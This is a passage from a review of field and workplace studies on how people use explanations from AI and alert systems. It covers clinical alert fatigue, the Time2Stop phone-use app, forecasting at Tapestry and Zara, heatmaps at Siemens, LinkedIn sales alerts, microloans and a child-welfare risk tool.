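Medical software provides longer records of how people respond to repeated messages. Many clinics use programs that interrupt doctors with warnings about drug interactions or reminders about overdue tests. These alerts mostly follow fixed rules, and they recommend an action instead of explaining an AI system's output. Doctors override many of them, and researchers often attribute this to alert fatigue.

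Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks. Their alert pointed out patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7 percent in each successive period, and was still between 30 and 40 percent at the end. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the length of a period as two weeks and the initial response rate as about 50 percent. These figures fit together:

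50% × 0.973¹⁸ ≈ 31%

The alert lost more than a third of its effect in eight months but continued to work. Boredom with this particular alert probably doesn't explain the decline, because Fierce Healthcare reports only 907 alerts, or about five per doctor. The doctors may have tired of alerts in general, or already considered some of the patients and ruled them out.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York.

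The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

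Six reminders are too few to rule out that clinicians tire of them. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of reminders before the new ones arrived. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug warnings, so acceptance had little room to fall.

A repeated reminder about the same patient often contains nothing new, so ignoring it can be reasonable. But people may overestimate what they have learned. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described reading an alert the first time and afterwards remembering only that it wasn't relevant, not which drugs it named. If researchers had asked whether the alert was still necessary, the answer would have suggested that the clinician had learned its content, but a short test would have shown that they had forgotten the drugs.

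### Warnings that change their appearance

The clearest evidence that familiar messages lose their effect comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over five working days. Attention fell during the week but partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their own phones or tablets over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a jiggling animation.

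The overnight recovery and the benefit of changing how the warnings looked both suggest that people had tired of them. If people had instead learned the content and no longer needed to read it, a night's rest or a red background should have made little difference.

Explanations differ from these warnings in ways that could matter. A security warning interrupts people and requires a response, while an explanation often sits beside a recommendation, where users can ignore it. Redesigning explanations to keep people's attention may also mislead users into thinking the AI is better, as the new look did for some people in Wang and Yin's experiments on updates.

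### Evidence from explanations themselves

Studies have found different changes in how people respond to explanations over time. In Bernardo and Seva's three-day study, participants shifted towards quick reading, which could mean that they had tired of the explanations or had become better at using them. In Altintas and colleagues' bread-shop experiment, people initially resisted good advice when it came with explanations, but this unwanted effect faded. In *Time2Stop* (2024), people became more responsive to prompts about smartphone use later in the trial, and the increase was largest when the prompts included explanations.

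None of these studies shows that a helpful explanation loses its effect after weeks of use. That claim is inferred mainly from studies of clinical alerts, security warnings and a chatbot's manner. The inference is plausible for frequent, repetitive explanations, because repetition was associated with lower responses to both alerts and warnings. It is weaker for explanations that people open only when they disagree with the system. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to measure habituation to the explanations alone.

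## What have field experiments on explanations found?

*Time2Stop* offers the most direct evidence from everyday use, because it compared the same AI system with and without explanations on people's own phones for four weeks. Most other experiments involving real work or real money either lasted under an hour or changed something else along with the explanation.

### Prompts to put down the phone

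Time2Stop is an Android app for people who want to use their phones less. Users choose which apps it monitors. While one of these is open, a statistical model estimates from the phone's sensors and recent activity whether the person is overusing it. If so, a window covers the screen, and the user must either leave the app or type 12 random digits to continue. The window also shows a question about whether they agree that they shouldn't be using the app now.

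The explanation was a row of icons for the three kinds of information that had contributed most to the prediction, such as location, physical activity or app usage. Users could tap a button for slightly more detail, for example "time at frequent locations".

The study lasted eight weeks. Participants spent the first two labelling their own phone use as overuse or not, which provided data to train the model. After a week's break and a week in which the researchers measured normal use, they received prompts for four weeks. Each day, they got one of four types, in an order that varied between people:

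- **Random:** prompts at random moments, at a rate based on the person's own labels.
- **Fixed:** prompts timed by a personal model that never changed.
- **Adaptive:** prompts timed by a personal model that the system retrained every night on the user's answers.
- **Adaptive with explanations:** prompts timed by the same adaptive model, with the icons added.

Of the 127 people who began, 49 dropped out, about half of them because of technical problems. The researchers excluded another seven whose data didn't cover all four types. The remaining 71 were aged 18 to 27 and scored high on a smartphone addiction scale. They received about 24 prompts a day and answered the question on 82 percent of them.

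The researchers counted a prompt as accurate if the user agreed with it, and defined "receptivity" as the share of prompts after which people left the app. They divided each person's results by that person's results with random prompts. They reported app use as a share of use in the week without prompts.

| Measure | Random | Adaptive | Adaptive with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as judged by users | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.98 |
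| Receptivity | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Visits to watched apps | 93.0% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Time in watched apps | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.7% |

Explanations raised judged accuracy by 53.8 percent over the same adaptive method without them (p < 0.05). They raised receptivity by 11.4 percent, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The type of prompt made no significant difference to time spent in the monitored apps (p = 0.62). People spent 214 minutes a day in those apps before the prompts began, compared with about 196 on days with explanations and 192 on adaptive days without explanations.

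The number of visits is a less reliable measure, because someone who obeys a prompt and returns ten minutes later adds a visit. The paper's abstract reports reductions of 7.0 percent with explanations and 8.9 percent without, but its detailed results imply 8.3 and 10.2 percent. In both sets of figures, visits fell slightly more without explanations, but the difference was not significant.

When the researchers excluded the early days, which a national holiday had disrupted, receptivity rose by 64 percent with explanations and 19 percent without. Nightly retraining may have improved the timing of both kinds of prompt, but it can't account for the gap because both kinds used the same model. However, each person contributed at most five days with explanations and five without to these trends, and the researchers report no test of whether the trends differed.

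### Recognising overuse or agreeing with the prompt

The same model timed the prompts in both versions, so judged accuracy must have risen because the explanations changed how people judged similar interruptions. The explanations may have helped people notice that they were overusing their phones, as intended. They may also simply have made the prompts more convincing. An icon showing that the model had considered a person's location looks like evidence, even if it doesn't explain why being at home at ten in the evening is a problem.

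Participants' expectations could have added to this. The researchers briefly described the four types at the start but did not say which was active on which day. Three of them looked identical, so participants could recognise only the type with explanations, which was also the most advanced. One participant called it "clearly adaptive", although the adaptive prompts without explanations adapted in the same way.

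Nobody can measure phone overuse objectively, but a study could still test whether the icons helped people recognise overuse or persuaded them to agree with the system. Researchers could ask participants to judge the same moments again at the end of the day, without seeing the icons. Time2Stop allowed this kind of delayed labelling, but people hardly used it. Researchers could also show some participants randomly chosen icons, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with fraud analysts. If random icons raised agreement as much as the real ones, persuasion would be the likelier cause.

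Every answer became training data, so if the icons persuaded a user to agree with a badly timed prompt, the model would learn to interrupt at similar moments. Both adaptive versions shared that model, so the timing of the unexplained prompts would get worse too.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. For someone who agreed with 35 percent of random prompts, the averages in the table would correspond to agreeing with about 45 percent of unexplained adaptive prompts and 69 percent of explained ones. But a few people can strongly affect an average of ratios. In a hypothetical group of ten users, nine agree with every type of prompt equally often. The tenth agrees with 5 percent of random prompts, 10 percent of unexplained adaptive prompts and 40 percent of explained ones. The average ratio is 1.1 without explanations and 1.7 with them, an increase of 55 percent, although explanations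 made a difference for only one person. The study's statistical test allowed for skewed data, but the percentage increase it found may still overstate the change for a typical user.

### Changing the version every day

Because people switched versions daily, the effects of one version could carry over to the next day. A student might learn from Monday's icons that she overused her phone at home, and apply this on Tuesday, when the prompts had no icons. The difference between the versions would then look too small. It would look too large if prompts without reasons seemed arbitrary after a day of prompts with reasons.

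Carry-over is a particular problem in studies of app use, because a resolution to spend less time on a phone would affect whole days, not just the minute after a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their design could not show whether any version had lasting effects. They suspect that explanations led some people to leave an app but not to think more deeply about their habits, so those people soon came back.

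In interviews, some participants said the icons made them reflect, while others found them too broad or already knew they were overusing their phones. At the end, 45 percent ranked the version with explanations first, and 43 percent preferred the adaptive version without them. But 19 percent ranked the version with explanations third, compared with 8 percent for the version without them. Participants rated prompts with explanations as more effective and more trustworthy, but these differences were small.

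### Two forecasting models at a fashion company

An experiment at Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade, seems to show that employees make better use of an algorithm they can't understand than one they can. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store runs out if they send too few and is left with unsold stock if they send too many.

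Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the two models that gave allocators recommendations. For half of the decisions, the recommendations came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, a rule allocators could easily follow. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays. Allocators accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and performed better with it. When they overruled the simple model in situations where the two models performed about equally well, stores ran out of products more often and sold less.

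DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They describe one cause as "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, allocators came up with a story about how its inputs had led to the result, then overruled it because they believed they understood the situation better. They couldn't construct such a story for the machine-learning model. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test that model, which made them more willing to accept it.

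These results are a reason not to assume that people follow an algorithm more readily when they understand it. But they don't show what would happen if the company added an explanation to one model, because the two models also used different data and could recommend different quantities, and colleagues had helped build only one of them.

A small example shows why the data matters. Suppose a store sold 10 bags in each of two ordinary weeks and 40 during a promotion last week. If the simple model gives these weeks weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent, it recommends 25 bags:

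0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25

An allocator who knows the promotion has ended might sensibly send 12. The machine-learning model has information about promotions, so it might also recommend 12. The allocator would then overrule the simple model and accept the complex one without being overconfident in either case. At Tapestry, overruling lowered performance on average, so this can't explain all of the difference in acceptance, but it could explain some of it.

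Knowing an algorithm's inputs can help people decide when to depart from its advice. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes three demand-prediction experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants who knew which information the algorithm used were better at recognising when their own knowledge justified overriding it.

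Tapestry would have needed four groups of decisions to isolate the effect of understanding. For both the simple model and the machine-learning model, half of the recommendations would have come with an explanation of how the model worked and half without. Its actual experiment answers the practical question of whether a company should introduce a simple model or a complex one that its own staff have helped to build.

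### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, varied only whether workers saw an explanation and found that explanations helped substantially. Factory workers at Siemens in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All the workers saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

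The 48 workers in the analysis had worked for almost 14 years on average and knew the products. Those with heatmaps found 93 percent of defective boards, compared with 82 percent for those with only a score, and took no longer per board.

Workers who saw heatmaps reportedly rejected 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for workers without them. However, the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two faulty ones and wrongly flagging three good ones. Most of the heatmaps' benefit came from the 195 boards that the AI judged correctly.

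| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions rejected (of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total mistakes per worker | 13.4 | 2.9 |

The heatmaps prevented about ten mistakes per worker by reducing underreliance on the AI, but only about half a mistake by reducing overreliance. The AI's predictions alone would have produced five mistakes. Workers who saw only the score made many more than that, and workers with heatmaps made slightly fewer.

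In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. With heatmaps, they accepted 82.1 percent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 percent without them, but rejected only 50.8 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7 percent. The AI was again wrong in about five cases, so the change in overreliance is very uncertain. Still, the results suggest that heatmaps made radiologists agree with the AI more in general, which helped because it was usually right.

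The factory result may apply mainly to tasks in which people can quickly check what an explanation highlights. Once a worker knows where to look on a defective circuit board, the fault may be obvious, because the worker can compare the board with the reference picture. But a shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous even when a heatmap highlights it.

The factory study by Senoner and colleagues tested experts on a realistic task in a single session. The researchers call it a field experiment because it took place at the factory with its regular staff. But the workers judged prepared photographs for up to 35 minutes, and their answers did not determine what happened to any product. Defects were also more common than in normal work.

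### Reasons for sales staff

LinkedIn spent three months testing written explanations of a sales model's predictions in its own sales department. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes the software, which turns the model's most important inputs into sentences such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." When the model predicted that a customer would buy more, sales staff saw an alert and could open a page with the explanation.

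The researchers randomly split each salesperson's customers into a group with alerts and a group without. For job advertisements, salespeople completed 17.0 percent of possible additional sales to customers with alerts and 14.0 percent to customers without (p = 0.084). Average spending on job advertisements was $65,733 per customer with alerts and $32,626 without (p = 0.074). For recruiting software, the success rates were 9.6 percent with alerts and 5.9 percent without (p = 0.214). All three differences favoured the alerts, but none was significant at the usual 5 percent level. The spending result needs particular caution because its published margins of error would normally imply a p-value much smaller than 0.074.

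Even a clear increase in sales would not have shown that the reasons helped. Customers in the comparison group had no alerts, so the difference between the groups includes the effects of the prediction and the reminder to call. Salespeople may also have moved their effort from the comparison group to the customers with alerts. If every customer normally had a 15 percent chance of buying, and the alerts led staff to spend more time on half of them, the rates might become 17 and 13 percent. The experiment would show a gain of 4 points although total sales had not changed.

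Yang and colleagues also compared these alerts with older ones based on fixed rules. In LinkedIn's recruiting business, staff clicked on 2.3 percent of the new alerts and 1.7 percent of the old ones. In its training business, the rates were 5.9 and 2.4 percent. The researchers started counting a month after the launch to reduce the novelty effect, a precaution that many evaluations omit. But the two kinds of alert also recommended different customers. Staff also had to click to see the full reasons, so they probably left most of them unread.

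A later LinkedIn system gave account managers a score for every customer and a list of reasons. Jena, Yang and Tan (2023), in *Unlocking Sales Growth*, report that it increased renewal bookings by 8.08 percent in a randomised test. This is the combined effect of the scores and reasons. The reasons may have contributed, since sales staff in a focus group had said that scores alone were not very helpful.

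### Price recommendations at Zara

Zara managers became more willing to follow a pricing algorithm after the company changed the feedback on their results. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* summarises research by Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca on seven clearance sales. In a pilot, managers who followed the algorithm's price recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6 percent. After Zara introduced the algorithm worldwide, managers ignored its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time, and usually cut prices further.

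Managers received weekly reports on unsold stock and wanted to clear it quickly, while the algorithm was designed to maximize revenue by the end of the sale. Suppose a shop could sell 60 coats at €50 or 80 coats at €35. The lower price leaves 20 fewer coats on the racks but brings in €2,800 instead of €3,000. A manager who looks mainly at the stock report will think the higher price is a mistake.

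Zara then showed managers their revenue in a form that was easier to interpret, and those who had overridden the algorithm most often began to follow it more. The feedback addressed the reason managers disagreed with the algorithm, although it did not explain why the algorithm had chosen a price. A list of the inputs behind each recommendation might not have addressed that reason, because a manager could understand every input and still be trying to clear stock.

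The fact that managers followed the algorithm more often also doesn't by itself show how much money the new feedback earned. Managers who deviated more had earned less revenue, but they may have differed in other ways, such as having less popular stock.

### Explanations and real loans

Lending experiments come closer to measuring whether explanations improve final outcomes. Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information its evaluators received and whether they saw explanations of the algorithm's decisions. Evaluators who had only extensive information or only explanations did no better than the algorithm alone. Evaluators who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone.

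This is plausible, because an explanation is easier to question when someone has other facts to compare it with. If the algorithm rates an applicant as risky because of irregular income, an evaluator with the full file might see that the applicant is a farmer who earns most of their income at harvest. Without the file, the evaluator can only judge the explanation on general grounds. Approving fewer doubtful applicants would also reduce defaults, so lenders would still need to check how many loans each group approved.

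A related field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), suggests that explanations are not always necessary. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the experiment varied the amount of information and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, including those without a rationale, evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. The benefit was larger when evaluators overruled the algorithm because its output was inconsistent. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researchers encouraged them to question the algorithm's recommendations.

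People may avoid explanations when understanding the AI could cost them money. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), which was an experiment but not a field study, Chan asked participants to decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to overrule profitable recommendations. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions and avoided the explanations. Staff who are paid by results could therefore rarely open explanations, even those that contain something important.

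Some experts hardly respond to the AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment on admissions to a selective college, found that showing experts a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Explaining such a score would probably change few decisions unless the explanation made people take the score more seriously.

### Comparing the results

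The table separates what people did with the AI from the outcome the organisation or user ultimately cared about.

| Study | Setting and duration | Comparison | Behaviour | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time2Stop* | Own phones, four weeks of prompts | Same model with or without explanations | More agreement; slightly more people left the app | No further fall in app use |
| DeStefano and colleagues | Stock allocation at a fashion company | Simple model or complex model | Simple model overruled more | Worse performance with the simple model |
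| Senoner and colleagues, factory | Prepared images, up to 35 minutes | Same score with or without heatmap | More correct and fewer wrong predictions followed | 93% of defects found, compared with 82% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiology | Prepared images, up to 35 minutes | Same score with or without heatmap | More correct and more wrong predictions followed | Balanced accuracy up 4.7 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Sales at LinkedIn, three months | Alerts with reasons or no alerts | More clicks than on older alerts | Higher sales, not significant at 5% |
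| IESE Insight | Zara, seven clearance sales | Before and after clearer revenue feedback | Frequent overriders followed more advice | Effect of the feedback on revenue unclear |
| Lu and Zhang | Microloan company, two stages | Different combinations of information and explanations | Evaluators added value only with both | Fewer defaults than with the algorithm alone |

Some of these results closely match laboratory findings. The allocators who overruled the simple model resemble the bread-shop managers in Altintas and colleagues' experiment, who followed good advice less often after seeing how the algorithm calculated it. Both groups seem to have overestimated their own understanding. Zara's success with revenue feedback is also similar to that experiment, where participants who could compare the algorithm's total profit with their own reported more trust.

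The radiologists followed more wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps, just as people in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study stayed closer to wrong scores when they saw charts. In that study, however, the charts did not help when the scores were right. The effect of a persuasive explanation therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how often people would have accepted its correct advice without it.

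The factory and microloan experiments are more encouraging than most laboratory results. In both, people had good independent information to compare with the explanation, a picture of a faultless board in the factory and an extensive loan file in the microloan experiment. Such information is not enough on its own, since Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud analysts had purchase records and still gained nothing from the explanations. How quickly an expert can check the point an explanation raises may also matter.

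The systems in the table were classifiers, scoring models and forecasting rules, so none of these results directly concerns explanations that a language model writes in conversation. The experiments with clear comparisons were also short, while the longer ones changed several things at once. Senoner and colleagues could attribute the gain to heatmaps but observed each worker for half an hour. LinkedIn followed sales for three months but had no group that received the same alerts without reasons, so its study could not show whether the reasons themselves increased sales.

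## What do long deployments in workplaces show?

People who use an AI system at work for years can come to trust it while knowing its faults well. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) describes interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The freight company DB Schenker gave the researchers access, and the interviewees included truck drivers. The experts pointed out the system's imperfections, but their trust in it had grown.

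Inconsistencies in the system and frequent attempts to improve it disrupted this growth by making the system harder to control and understand. In Wang and Yin's short experiments, by contrast, people who noticed a bigger change after an update tended to see it as an improvement. But someone who plans deliveries with a system for years may have to relearn part of it after every change, and may remember earlier updates that caused new problems.

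*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, combines these interviews with several laboratory experiments, including one in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that people became more tolerant of a system's errors as they grew familiar with it, and warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. For example, a planner who knows that the system underestimates unloading times can correct for this and still trust the rest of the plan, but a planner who has stopped looking for errors would seem just as tolerant. The two might give similar answers in an interview, so researchers would also need to know which faulty plans each planner accepted.

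### Correct plans that experts rejected

The logistics experts also overrode correct decisions by the system to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver the hardest route for the third day in a row. A planner may agree that the plan is the cheapest and still give the route to someone else.

When a planner changes the cheapest plan for a driver's sake, a log of decisions would record underreliance, although the planner hasn't misjudged the system. If 90 of 100 plans are the cheapest possible and the planner changes 9 of those for this reason, underreliance is 10 percent. An explanation based on distances and delivery times wouldn't change these decisions, because the planner doesn't dispute either. An explanation could still help if it showed that the system hadn't taken the driver's previous two days into account, since the planner would then know what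 to check in other plans.

Zara's managers also rejected good recommendations because their goal differed from the algorithm's. Zara wanted them to adopt the algorithm's goal, whereas a logistics company may well want its planners to look after drivers. Researchers therefore need to know what an organisation expects of its staff before they count a rejected recommendation as a mistake.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

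In most experiments on errors, the researchers plant the mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an accidental fault in a system that people used for serious decisions. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The tool didn't show its inputs or give reasons for its scores.

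Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. Most scores that staff saw were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers used records from January 2015 to December 2017 and analyzed 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

| Reports | Share investigated |
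|---|---|
| Correct score called for the approval rule, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for the approval rule, after the tool's introduction | 71% |
| Displayed score triggered the approval rule | 66% |
| Displayed score triggered the approval rule by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other displayed scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

The first two rows suggest that the tool influenced staff. The increase began in the month the tool was introduced and persisted, although the county investigated about 45 percent of all reports before and after. Over the same period, the share of investigations that led to a new case or a link with an existing one rose from 37 to 44 percent.

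Staff often investigated when the tool understated the risk. Among reports that should have triggered the approval rule, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They responded less clearly to scores that were too high, except in the highest range. They also investigated 57 percent of the reports that triggered the approval rule by mistake. Some of those reports may have deserved an investigation for reasons outside the score, so this figure doesn't measure overreliance.

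Social workers' findings on their visits support many of these decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the families for services when the displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families. But this evidence covers only investigated reports, so it can't show how many children in need staff missed.

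### Did the staff notice the fault?

Staff could have made better decisions than the displayed scores suggested without realising that any score was wrong. Suppose a worker rates each report from 1 to 20 after hearing the call, averages that rating with the tool's score, and investigates if the average is at least 12. Two reports each show a score of 12. The first score is correct, and the worker rates the report 10, so the average is 11 and the worker doesn't investigate. The second score should have been 18. The worker rates that report 18, which raises the average to 15, and investigates. The worker has responded correctly to both reports without suspecting that the second score was wrong.

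De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that staff could still use the details of the call and look up the original records. Those records could be correct even when the tool had read a family's history as zero. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who joined later might not have developed the same ability to interpret the records, and the study doesn't show whether they would have done as well.

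An explanation could have exposed the fault. If the tool had given "no previous contact with child services" as a reason for a low score, a worker who had the family's thick file open would have seen the problem at once. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might instead have trusted the tool's summary and stopped checking the original records. In Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who saw charts stayed closer to wrong scores, even though the CV contradicted the charts. Hotline staff might respond differently because they have more training and more reason to check, but none of them saw an explanation.

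Professionals may also resist errors in one direction better than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had led to incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Hotline staff were better at responding to understated risk, perhaps because missing a child in danger seemed worse than making an unnecessary visit. Averaging over both kinds of error would hide these differences.

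### Eighteen months with a tool for infants

The hotline staff could compare a score with their own information, but the tool didn't help them do so. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that came to design its explanations around this kind of comparison. For 18 months at a Norwegian hospital, the researchers followed the development of a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old, but treatment is more effective if it starts earlier.

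The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. But when asked what explanations they needed, the clinicians couldn't say, even with mock-ups in front of them. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited to see what they would ask.

For the first infant, the tool's estimate matched the clinicians' view that the risk was low, and the clinicians showed little interest. For the second, the tool estimated a risk of 1 percent, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

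The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant. One repeatedly replayed a ten-second section of the video until the other two saw the same signs. The developers therefore created a graph of the model's predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the sections where it was high.

Clinicians first used the graph with the third infant, whose predicted risk was 8 percent. It led them to the last 30 seconds of the video, where they noticed a clenched fist. They saw no other signs, so they thought the fist was probably a coincidence. The clearest disagreement was over the eighth infant, for whom the tool predicted a 76 percent risk while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the child did poorly on it. The clinicians still saw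 no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians wanted to check predictions against their own assessments more than they wanted to know how the model worked. The team's software developer said that explainable AI had not convinced the clinicians. But the graph is a kind of explanation, since it shows which parts of the video the model rated as risky, much as a heatmap does for parts of an image. The case therefore supports explanations that direct experts to evidence they can judge, as does Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment.

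The graph could also give clinicians too much confidence. It showed when the predicted risk was high, but it didn't show that the clenched fist had caused the increase. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may assume the model reasons as they do and give its predictions too much weight. If they disagree with the model, they may also assume they have missed something, which was the first thought of the clinician who saw the 76 percent prediction.

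### From development to routine use

The study was long, but it mainly shows how clinicians helped shape a new tool. The hospital let the team show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the study couldn't measure how often a prediction would have changed the initial decision. The tool also changed between infants, and the clinicians gave the team feedback after every case. In routine use, they would have less reason to discuss each prediction and might not have time to replay the video.

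Only three clinicians and nine infants took part. About one in ten infants in the hospital's screening programme has cerebral palsy, so the chance that none of nine randomly chosen infants has it is

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

The study therefore provides very little evidence about how clinicians would respond if the tool missed a child with the condition. Two of the four researchers were also among the people studied, and one of them could benefit financially if the hospital and university commercialise the tool. The other two collected and analysed the data to reduce the risk of bias.

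In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether the need for explanations changes with experience. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care in Australia. During the interviews, the clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours in advance, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Each alert came with three factors that had contributed to it, such as the patient's breathing rate.

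Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are important for establishing trust at first but matter less as clinicians gain expertise and get to know the tool. This is plausible, and it fits the shift towards quicker reading in Bernardo and Seva's three-day study. But none of the 14 clinicians reported experience with an AI-driven decision tool, and they discussed this one in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, so they were predicting how their needs would change.

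The scenarios also contained only correct alerts. The explanations came from two methods, which sometimes gave different factors for the same alert. Clinicians didn't consider this a major problem as long as the alert was accurate. But on a ward, they wouldn't yet know whether it was accurate, and a factor that didn't fit the patient might be their only sign of a false alarm. So even after years of use, they could need explanations most for unusual alerts.

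A hospital could test this prediction by recording how often staff open the reasons and how they respond to true and false alarms. Embi and Leonard's study of clinical-trial alerts shows that hospitals can keep this kind of record for months.

### Who sees the explanations?

In many organisations, the people who see explanations are the engineers who build the system. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation methods, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used or viewed them. Organisations mostly used explanations to help engineers check and correct models before deployment. In five of the eight examples the researchers selected, the explanations were for engineers. In the other three, they were for loan officers,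 insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to end users. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, partly because a model can rely on coincidental patterns in its data. An engineer can use such a conflict to find a fault, but a loan officer may not know whether to doubt the explanation, the model or their own judgement. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. More generally, organisations often had no clear idea what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

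These interviews give a better picture of developers' views than of users' experience. Among the interviewees whose organisations had deployed explanations or studied their use, about half were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that develops guidance on responsible AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews took place before chatbots began giving written reasons to millions of people, and end users probably see far more explanations now.

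The cerebral palsy project suggests that developers can still struggle to explain AI systems to end users. Its researchers had tried several technical explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. In interviews, the developers said they had wanted to understand the model because they felt responsible for its predictions, and had assumed the clinicians wanted the same. Sporsem and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 30 practices for working out what explanations a system should provide, most of which had never been evaluated in real projects.

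If an organisation shows explanations only to its engineers, a long study of its other staff can show how trust and reliance develop without explanations, as the hotline study did, but it can't measure what explanations contribute.

### What interviews and observation can establish

Interviews help explain why people act as they do. A log of rejected plans would not have shown that the logistics experts were protecting their colleagues. Observation can reveal habits that people find hard to describe, such as how the Norwegian clinicians replayed a video to reach agreement. Sporsem and colleagues mention another study that found interviews more efficient than focus groups or surveys for identifying what explanations people needed, but it didn't test observation.

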